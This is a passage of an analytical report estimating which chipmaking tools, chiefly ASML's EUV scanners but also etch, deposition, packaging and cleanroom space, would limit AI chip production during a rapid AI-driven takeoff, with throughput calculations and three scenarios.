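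The starting year also matters because ASML had already raised its EUV output sharply in 2026, so the table includes 2025. Applied's figures are system sales for the quarter ending in July, and its 2028 figure is simply double the 2026 one.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 plan | Growth from 2026 | Growth from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, standard EUV scanners | 44 | 65 | 110 | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
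| ASML, immersion scanners | 130 | 130 | 220 | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| Applied Materials, quarterly system sales | $5.5 billion | $7 billion | $14 billion | 2 times | 2.5 times |

From 2025 to 2028, ASML's EUV output and Applied's system output would both grow about two and a half times. Applied's real growth is probably a little lower, because it has raised its prices. Both 2028 figures could change, since Applied may not fill all its new capacity and, in July, ASML had not committed to its second 30% increase.

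### Faster scanners and upgrades

Counting scanners leaves out increases in their speed. MarketBeat gives a speed of 260 wafers an hour for the NXE:3800F, a newer standard EUV scanner, while ASML's original target for the NXE:3800E was at least 220. If every standard EUV scanner ASML made in 2026 ran at 220 and every one it made in 2028 ran at 260, the 2028 machines could expose 1.69 × 260/220, or almost exactly twice, as many wafers as the 2026 machines, which would match Applied's doubling.

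The real gain will be smaller, because ASML has also made the NXE:3800E faster. Applied and Lam are improving their tools too, so faster scanners narrow the gap only if process tools improve more slowly. ASML expects its 1,000-watt light source to allow about 330 wafers an hour by 2031.

ASML can also speed up scanners that chipmakers already own. In a July interview, ASML (2026) attributed strong upgrade sales to customers who wanted more productivity from their machines. If chipmakers had 300 EUV scanners (a round number for illustration), an upgrade that made each one 10% faster would add as much capacity as 30 new scanners. By comparison, ASML's planned expansion for 2027 adds only about 20 scanners to its annual output. Lam also sells upgrades, along with maintenance robots that reduce its tools' downtime.

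However, each wafer is likely to need more machine time. Lam expects its potential sales per NAND wafer to double as the chips exceed 500 layers, partly because taller stacks take longer to process. If each wafer needed twice as long in an etcher, doubling the number of etchers would not increase the number of wafers processed. DRAM makers are also using EUV for more layers, so each of their wafers needs more scanner time.

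### When does a second supplier help?

Two companies don't automatically increase output faster than one. If each makes 50 etchers a year and grows by 30%, their combined output rises from 100 to 130, the same as for a single company that starts at 100 and grows at that rate. A second supplier helps most when the first falls behind and the second can grow faster to compensate.

In dielectric etch, for example, Tokyo Electron had 60% of the market in about 2021 and Lam had 36%. Suppose fabs want to double their purchases from 100 machines to 200, but Tokyo Electron can raise its output by only 69%, from 60 to 101. If the smaller companies double theirs from 4 to 8, Lam would have to supply the remaining 91, about 2.5 times its original 36. That would be difficult, but every machine Lam made beyond 72, double its original output, would make up part of Tokyo Electron's shortfall. In EUV, no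 other company can make up a shortfall at ASML.

The fab must also have qualified both companies' tools for the step. Qualification usually takes 18 to 24 months, so a fab that installed a second company's etcher at the end of 2026 could probably start using it in production in the second half of 2028. Until then, if Lam's Akara were the only etcher it had qualified for a step, the fab would depend on Lam for that step as much as it depends on ASML for EUV.

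A single supplier can still expand quickly. The number of Lam's Akara etchers in use has doubled every year since launch, and Lam expects it to double again in 2027. Doubling is easier from a small base, though, and Lam already had a large business making etchers.

Competitors may also limit each other's growth if they buy parts from the same supplier, such as VAT for vacuum valves. Suppose toolmakers use 100 valves, and Applied uses 40 of them. If the valve maker can raise its output only to 150 and Applied gets the 80 it needs to double its production, Applied's rivals are left with 70, up from 60. They can then grow by only 17%, however much factory space they have. Lam is trying to prevent such shortages by passing its customers' forecasts to its suppliers and some of their suppliers.

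### Cleanroom space

Early in 2026, many chipmakers had nowhere to put more tools. They have to install tools in cleanrooms, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers, and new cleanrooms take a long time to build. In January, ASML said its growth that year would depend mainly on when its customers' new fabs were ready.

In the spring of 2026, Lam expected worldwide spending on wafer fab equipment to reach about $140 billion that year, with cleanroom space as the limit. By July it had raised its forecast to a little over $150 billion. Archer attributed the increase to customers finding some extra space and dealing with the tools that were slowing down the rest of the fab. Where a Lam machine was the bottleneck, Lam helped the customer process more wafers with it, which sometimes freed money for the next bottleneck.

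Applied also reported in August that its customers were finding ways around the lack of space. One of its new deposition tools for DRAM takes up 20% less cleanroom space than earlier models, so a fab can fit five where it used to fit four.

Chipmakers found room for about 7% more spending in these ways, but much larger increases will require new fabs. Bettinger estimated in July that the bigger chipmakers would open eight to ten new fabs by the end of 2027. Applied's customers announced more than ten new fab projects in one quarter, though these won't need tools until later.

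Sales in 2026 therefore don't show how fast toolmakers could have expanded, because some might have sold more if their customers had had room for more tools. As the new fabs open, tool supply is more likely to become the limit. KLA's executives expect equipment spending to pass $200 billion in 2027, about a third more than Lam's estimate for 2026. ASML's planned 30% increase would almost match that growth, but chipmakers might spend more than $200 billion if they could get the tools.

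Chipmakers may also choose to expand slowly because earlier booms ended in slumps. Van Gerven quotes Elon Musk's complaint that companies such as TSMC, Samsung and Micron aren't comfortable expanding nearly as fast as he would like. Musk is planning his own chip factory in Texas, called Terafab. Euronext's *asml capacity upgrade soothes ai chip bottleneck fears* reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the company's expansion plans take the project into account. Van Gerven suggests that ASML could become the bottleneck after all if Terafab goes ahead.

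## Which equipment would limit chip output in an AI-driven takeoff?

A takeoff is a period when AI progress speeds up sharply, partly because AI does the work that produces more AI. During one, EUV scanners are more likely to limit chip output than any other single type of tool, but some other type would probably run short first. If robots took over toolmaking, this would be much less certain.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains why demand for chips could rise quickly. If a chip costs about $2 an hour to run but can do the work of a human knowledge worker, it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Investors would then put trillions of dollars into making more chips, and AI companies would use their AI workers to speed up chip production.

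### The scarcest tool sets the limit

The scarcest type of tool caps the output of the whole industry, just as it does in a single fab, because chipmakers need their tools in roughly fixed proportions:

AI chips a year = the smallest value, over all tool types, of (tools available / tools needed per unit of output)

AI chip output can be measured in gigawatts, where one gigawatt is enough chips to fill a data centre that draws that much power. If the world's scanners could support 200 gigawatts of new chips a year and its etchers 300, the industry would make 200, and more etchers would not increase output.

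### EUV scanners per gigawatt

In his March 2026 interview, Patel worked out how many EUV scanners it takes to make a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips each year by counting EUV passes, each of which exposes a whole wafer once.

| Wafers for one gigawatt | EUV passes per wafer | Total EUV passes |
|---|---|---|
| 55,000 at 3 nm | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM | About 5 on average (implied) | 0.9 million |
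| 231,000 in all | | 2 million |

At 75 wafers an hour and 90% uptime, one scanner makes 75 × 0.9 × 8,760, or about 591,000, passes a year. Two million passes a year therefore require about 3.4 scanners, which Patel rounds to 3.5. He expects chipmakers to have 700 EUV scanners by the end of the decade, including the 250 to 300 they already had. If all 700 made AI chips, they could support about 200 gigawatts a year.

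ASML has raised its plans since then. If it makes 65 standard scanners in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 a year from 2028 to 2030, chipmakers will have 730 to 780 in 2030, enough for about 215 to 230 gigawatts. The new plans change Patel's ceiling only slightly, because so many of the scanners in use in 2030 already exist or were already on order.

Chips for phones and computers need EUV too. The analytics firm Enverus estimates that AI used 20–25% of EUV passes in 2025 and will use about 30% by 2030. Thirty percent of Patel's 200 gigawatts would be 60 gigawatts, but Enverus forecasts 18 to 35 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030. The two estimates must also differ in something else, such as the number of scanners or the passes needed per gigawatt. Patel's figure is best read as an upper limit on the AI chips the scanners could support if AI companies outbid everyone else.

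The ceiling depends heavily on scanner throughput, because doubling a scanner's speed halves the number needed. The table applies two gains to Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour. The first is the 50% that ASML expects from its 1,000-watt light source, according to Wccftech's *ASML Set to Boost Chip Output by Ramping EUV Power*, and the second is a doubling.

| Average wafers an hour | Scanners per gigawatt | Gigawatts from 700 scanners |
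|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3.4 | 207 |
| 112.5 | 2.3 | 310 |
| 150 | 1.7 | 414 |

To reach these averages, chipmakers would have to upgrade their old scanners as well as buy faster new ones.

Higher scanner prices would not deter buyers. Patel puts the cost of 3.5 scanners at $1.2 billion and the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $50 billion. If scanners cost three times as much, the extra $2.4 billion would add less than 5% to the cost of the first data centre, and the same scanners could make another gigawatt of chips every year after that. A higher price would give ASML more money to expand, but expansion would still be limited by how fast ASML and its suppliers can train opticians and build factories.

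### Etch and deposition chambers per gigawatt

The same calculation is much harder for etch and deposition, because chipmakers don't publish how many of these steps a wafer goes through. Kanarik and colleagues come closest to giving a count, writing that making a chip takes hundreds of specialised steps, nearly half of which need plasma processes such as etching and deposition.

Suppose every wafer goes through 400 plasma steps of four minutes each. A chamber that runs 90% of the time can do about 118,000 steps a year. The 231,000 wafers needed for a gigawatt of chips require 92.4 million steps, so processing them in a year would take about 780 chambers, or 195 tools with four chambers each. On these assumptions, 200 gigawatts a year would need about 156,000 chambers.

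It isn't clear whether the industry already has that many chambers. Applied Materials monitors more than 37,000 and AMEC has sold more than 9,300, but many more from Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and others are in use. The estimate could also easily be wrong by a factor of two, since DRAM and logic wafers don't take the same number of steps.

An average also hides the risk of a shortage of one type of chamber. A four-minute step on the 3 nm wafers needs about half a chamber per gigawatt, while a 17-minute ALD step needs about two. If a new transistor design adds ten of these ALD steps, each gigawatt needs another 20 ALD chambers, and spare etch chambers can't substitute for them.

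Memory accounts for a larger share of the demand for process tools than of the demand for EUV scanners. DRAM makes up almost three-quarters of the wafers in Patel's calculation but well under half of the EUV passes. A shift towards AI chips with more memory would therefore raise demand for etch and deposition tools faster than demand for EUV scanners.

### Why packaging and memory ran short first

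Scanners were not the main limit on AI chips in 2025. An AI chip combines logic with stacks of a fast kind of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and TSMC joins them using a packaging process called CoWoS. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic.

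On those figures, if phone and computer makers had given up all their capacity, AI could have used about eight times as much advanced logic but only about 1.1 times as much packaging. Patel argues that little phone and computer capacity is left to shift to AI, but Epoch's 12% suggests there was still plenty in 2025, at least for a buyer willing to pay enough. In a sudden takeoff, outbidding phone makers would be the quickest way to get more logic chips, because it needs no new scanners.

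Packaging also shows how quickly manufacturers can expand capacity at an easier bottleneck. Epoch's figures imply that CoWoS capacity grew almost fivefold, from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 at the end of 2025. ASML's EUV sales rose only from 44 scanners in 2024 to 48 in 2025. Applied Materials expects its packaging revenue to grow by more than 70% in 2026, so toolmakers are still adding capacity quickly.

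Patel expects the main bottleneck to shift to ASML by 2028 or 2029, and a rough calculation supports this. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the computing capacity that AI companies add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If their use of advanced logic wafers also doubled every nine months, it would grow from 12% to 100% of the 2025 supply in a little over two years, by late 2027. Better chips account for part of the growth in computing capacity, and wafer supply is growing too, so a date a year or two later is plausible.

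### Saving EUV by using other tools

The proportions aren't completely fixed, because chipmakers can print the same layer in different ways. If a pattern is too fine for a single exposure, they can split it between two masks and repeat the loop of coating, exposure and etch for each. *EUV Requirements Halved?* (Patel, Cozma and Ahmad, 2023) explains that each extra loop can add dozens of steps. A chipmaker can also replace EUV with several DUV exposures, each with its own loop.

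Applied Materials offers a third method, pattern shaping. Its Sculpta tool fires a ribbon of plasma at the wafer at an angle to stretch the printed features in one direction. The fab prints the pattern once with looser spacing, then stretches the features until they are as close together as two exposures would place them. The table compares the three methods for one fine layer, assuming 20 other steps per loop and four DUV exposures.

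| Method | EUV passes | DUV passes | Other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two EUV exposures | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| One EUV exposure and pattern shaping | 1 | 0 | About 21 |
| Four DUV exposures | 0 | 4 | 80 |

Switching to DUV saves the most EUV capacity but doubles the other work. If etchers or inspection tools were already scarce, they would limit the fab's output instead. The fab would also need more immersion scanners, and ASML has found it harder to expand production of these in 2026 than of EUV scanners.

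Pattern shaping reduces the number of EUV passes and process steps. Applied estimated in 2023 that an extra EUV loop costs about $350 million in equipment for every 100,000 wafers a month, and that shaping saves $250 million of that. But Patel and colleagues point out that it works only on some layers. It can make wires wider or bring their ends closer together, but can't fit more wires into the same area. If it removed five of the 20 EUV passes on a 3 nm wafer, a gigawatt would need 2.9 scanners instead of 3.4, and 700 scanners would support 240 gigawatts. Chipmakers would then depend on Applied for a tool that has no obvious second supplier.

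AI companies could also go back to making AI chips at 7 nm on DUV scanners. Patel's interviewer suggested this because a newer Nvidia chip does only about three times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the 7 nm A100. Patel replied that this comparison understates how much performance would be lost. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip but only about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips. Each older chip has less computing power, so a large AI model has to be spread over more of them and loses more time to communication.

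As evidence, Patel cited a roughly 20-fold difference in performance between two generations of Nvidia chips on some models. But both generations used the same class of manufacturing process, so the gap came from design and networking, and a new 7 nm chip could include some of the same improvements. Patel thinks chipmakers might make such chips if demand were extreme enough. This would be an expensive way to get more computing power, but it is an alternative to waiting for EUV scanners.

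### How much could AI speed up process development?

If AI could quickly work out recipes, chamber conditioning and defect-detection software, new toolmakers would catch up faster in etch, deposition and parts of inspection. A company copying EUV scanners would still need mirrors, lasers and factories. But if toolmakers have to learn mainly from slow tests on real wafers, established companies would keep most of their advantage even with AI.

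The best experiment on this question is a simulated etching game at Lam Research, in which the top engineer found a working recipe for $105,000. Kanarik and colleagues also had three algorithms play 100 times each without human help, and only 13 of the 300 runs cost less than the engineer's. They let one unsuccessful run continue, and it needed $739,000 to succeed.

Letting an algorithm take over partway could halve the engineer's cost, but only if the handover was well timed. When the engineer handed over too early, the algorithms usually did worse than the engineer. Handing over too late raised the cost again, because the algorithms were better at the fine adjustments near the end.

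Without human help, the algorithms lost because each experiment was expensive, they started with no knowledge of etching, and they did not use the pictures of the etched hole that the engineers could see. Today's AI models are trained on the published science and can interpret images, so the experiment is weak evidence about what AI can do in 2026. Its more lasting lesson is that even a good player needs some real data near the target, where small changes in the settings interact.

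Researchers have since also used the game to study people. MRS (2024), a Materials Research Society conference abstract, reports that they used it to compare the value of experience and education. Others have given AI the kind of knowledge the algorithms lacked. In *VPEvolve* (2026), a language model writes recipes for correcting a mask so that the scanner prints the intended shape. It can consult process manuals and look at the part of the design where an error occurred, and it keeps the changes that help. Each test allowed only ten runs of the commercial correction software, so the model had to learn from little data. But the work used a 45 nm design and tested the recipes in software, not on wafers.

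In *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI*, Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026) did mask calculations up to 57 times as fast with graphics processors and AI, and used some of the saved time for more thorough corrections. On test wafers at the Belgian research centre imec, the range of scanner settings that gave a good pattern grew by 35%, and edge-position errors fell by 19%.

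Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also explain why speeding up one part of a job has limited value, a rule known as Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / [(1 − p) + p / s]

Suppose engineers spend half of a development project planning and analysing, and the other half waiting for wafers. If AI did the planning and analysis 50 times as fast, the project would still take just over half as long as before.

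AI could save more time by reducing the number of tests. If it chose settings that succeeded in the first round of wafer processing and ageing instead of the third, the 14½ months estimated earlier would fall to under five. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, a review article, describes a similar division of labour, in which engineers use simulations to choose what to try and physical runs to check the result. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, warns that testing becomes the bottleneck in chip design if AI produces ideas faster than engineers can test them.

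On this evidence, AI will probably weaken the advantage that comes from recipes, but it won't remove the need for qualification. Faster recipe development would help imitators most, since established toolmakers already have working recipes for their own machines. In a takeoff with open trade, it would therefore do little to relieve a shortage of tools, but it would help much more in a country that had to develop its own.

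### Sceptics and optimists

In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States estimates the effect of an AI that can do all digital office work at ten times human speed. The growth of leading-edge capacity would rise only from 14% a year to about 17–18% over the next two or three years. The main reasons are that ASML can't expand quickly, wafers take months to process, and curing concrete and running reliability tests take a fixed time. Humanoid robots would make little difference, because advanced fabs are already automated apart from maintenance and repair.

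The engineer calls the estimate a guess, and it looks too low for scanners. ASML's planned growth of 30% a year doesn't depend on any such AI. The article says an increase from 65 EUV scanners a year to more than 200 within two years would change its conclusion. ASML's plan for 110 in 2028 is well short of that, but it shows that output is less fixed than the article suggests. The point about wafer tests is stronger, because a fab can learn about a slow failure only by waiting for it or finding a reliable way to speed it up.

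Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes the optimistic case in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, and assumed that AI and robots could do all the work and that each industry kept using its 2017 methods. Such an economy could double its output in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time, because it could build new workers as well as new machines.

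Binder's calculation also uses fixed proportions, but for whole industries rather than single tools. He finds that chips and robots would be such a small part of the economy that a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly slow its growth. This addresses the objection about cost, but it doesn't rule out a shortage of parts. If mirror production doubled every three years while everything else doubled every year, the supply of EUV scanners would soon fall behind, however cheap the mirrors were. Tables for 402 industries are too coarse to show whether this would happen.

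### Three versions of a takeoff

#### A demand boom within a few years

If demand jumped in 2027, packaging, memory and cleanroom space would probably limit output first, followed by EUV scanners from about 2028. The sequence is more certain than the dates. This forecast is the best supported of the three because many of the relevant factories and machines are already under construction or on order.

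Past sudden jumps in demand suggest that ASML could expand output faster than it plans to. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, looked at such jumps, mostly in wartime. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. A 1.4-fold increase would raise ASML's planned factor from 1.3 to 1.82, and output would grow from 65 standard EUV scanners in 2026 to about 215 in 2028.

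That is probably too optimistic. Patel counts about 18 mirrors in each scanner (presumably including those before the mask), so making 215 scanners a year would take almost 3,900 mirrors, compared with about 1,200 for 65 scanners. He thinks fewer than 1,000 people at Zeiss make these optics, and their skills take a long time to learn. Wartime governments could convert car factories to make tanks, but there are no similar factories to convert for EUV mirrors.

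Suppliers may also expand too little because they doubt the forecasts. Patel says each company in the chain tends to build less than its customer asks for. If each of four companies in a row planned for 90% of what its customer asked for, the last would prepare for only 66% of the original demand.

Etch, deposition and inspection tools as a group are less likely than EUV scanners to limit chip output, but a shortage of one type of tool still could. The most likely candidates are lithography tracks and the tools for steps where fabs have qualified only one supplier.

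#### A build-out over ten years

Over a decade, EUV scanners would still be the most likely limit among the tools, but confidence in this is only moderate because ten years is long enough for Zeiss to build factories and train people. If ASML's output grew by 30% a year from 2026 to 2036, it would rise almost 14-fold, to about 900 scanners a year. Faster light sources and pattern shaping would also let each scanner support more chip production.

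New makers of process tools would also have time for several rounds of qualification, and AI could help them with recipes. This would make a lasting shortage of ordinary etchers or deposition tools unlikely. A shortage of some specialised tool that a future transistor will need is harder to rule out, because nobody knows yet what that tool will be.

EUV scanners are more likely to limit chip output in a country cut off from foreign equipment than in the world as a whole. Such a country could probably make most process tools well before it could make EUV scanners in volume, even if China's prototype leads to working chips around 2030.

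By then, the main limit might be electricity to run the chips rather than equipment to make them. In Binder's model of the build-out, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, so AI companies could run short of power before they run short of chips.

#### Robots that make the tools

If robots could build factories and assemble machines, precision optics and the instruments that check them would most likely limit chip output. Confidence in this forecast is low, because no such economy has existed and AI might find another way to print chips.

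The robots themselves would take time to build. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's present output of precision reducers, the gears that let small motors move heavy limbs, is enough for only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. They think production could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand suddenly jumped, partly because the gears need accuracy in micrometres rather than nanometres and can be made without a cleanroom. EUV mirrors need far greater accuracy, so robots would probably help with buildings, pumps and tool frames long before they helped with mirrors.

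Binder argues that a few tasks robots can't do would not stop growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran out. The argument is weaker for mirror-making, because a former warehouse worker can't quickly become an optician. It would be stronger if AI could guide new workers through each step, or if the hard part of the job were judgement rather than manual skill.

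Tools that take longer to build would also be harder to supply in an economy that doubled every year. The Samsung engineer's article gives a lead time of 12 to 18 months for an EUV scanner. If deliveries doubled every year and each scanner took 18 months, ASML would have to start 2^1.5, or about 2.8, scanners for each one it finished. For an etcher that took six months, the ratio would be about 1.4. At ASML's planned growth of 30% a year, the scanner ratio is about 1.5. The faster the economy grew, the more parts, staff and floor space would be tied up in unfinished scanners, unless robots could also speed up building and testing.
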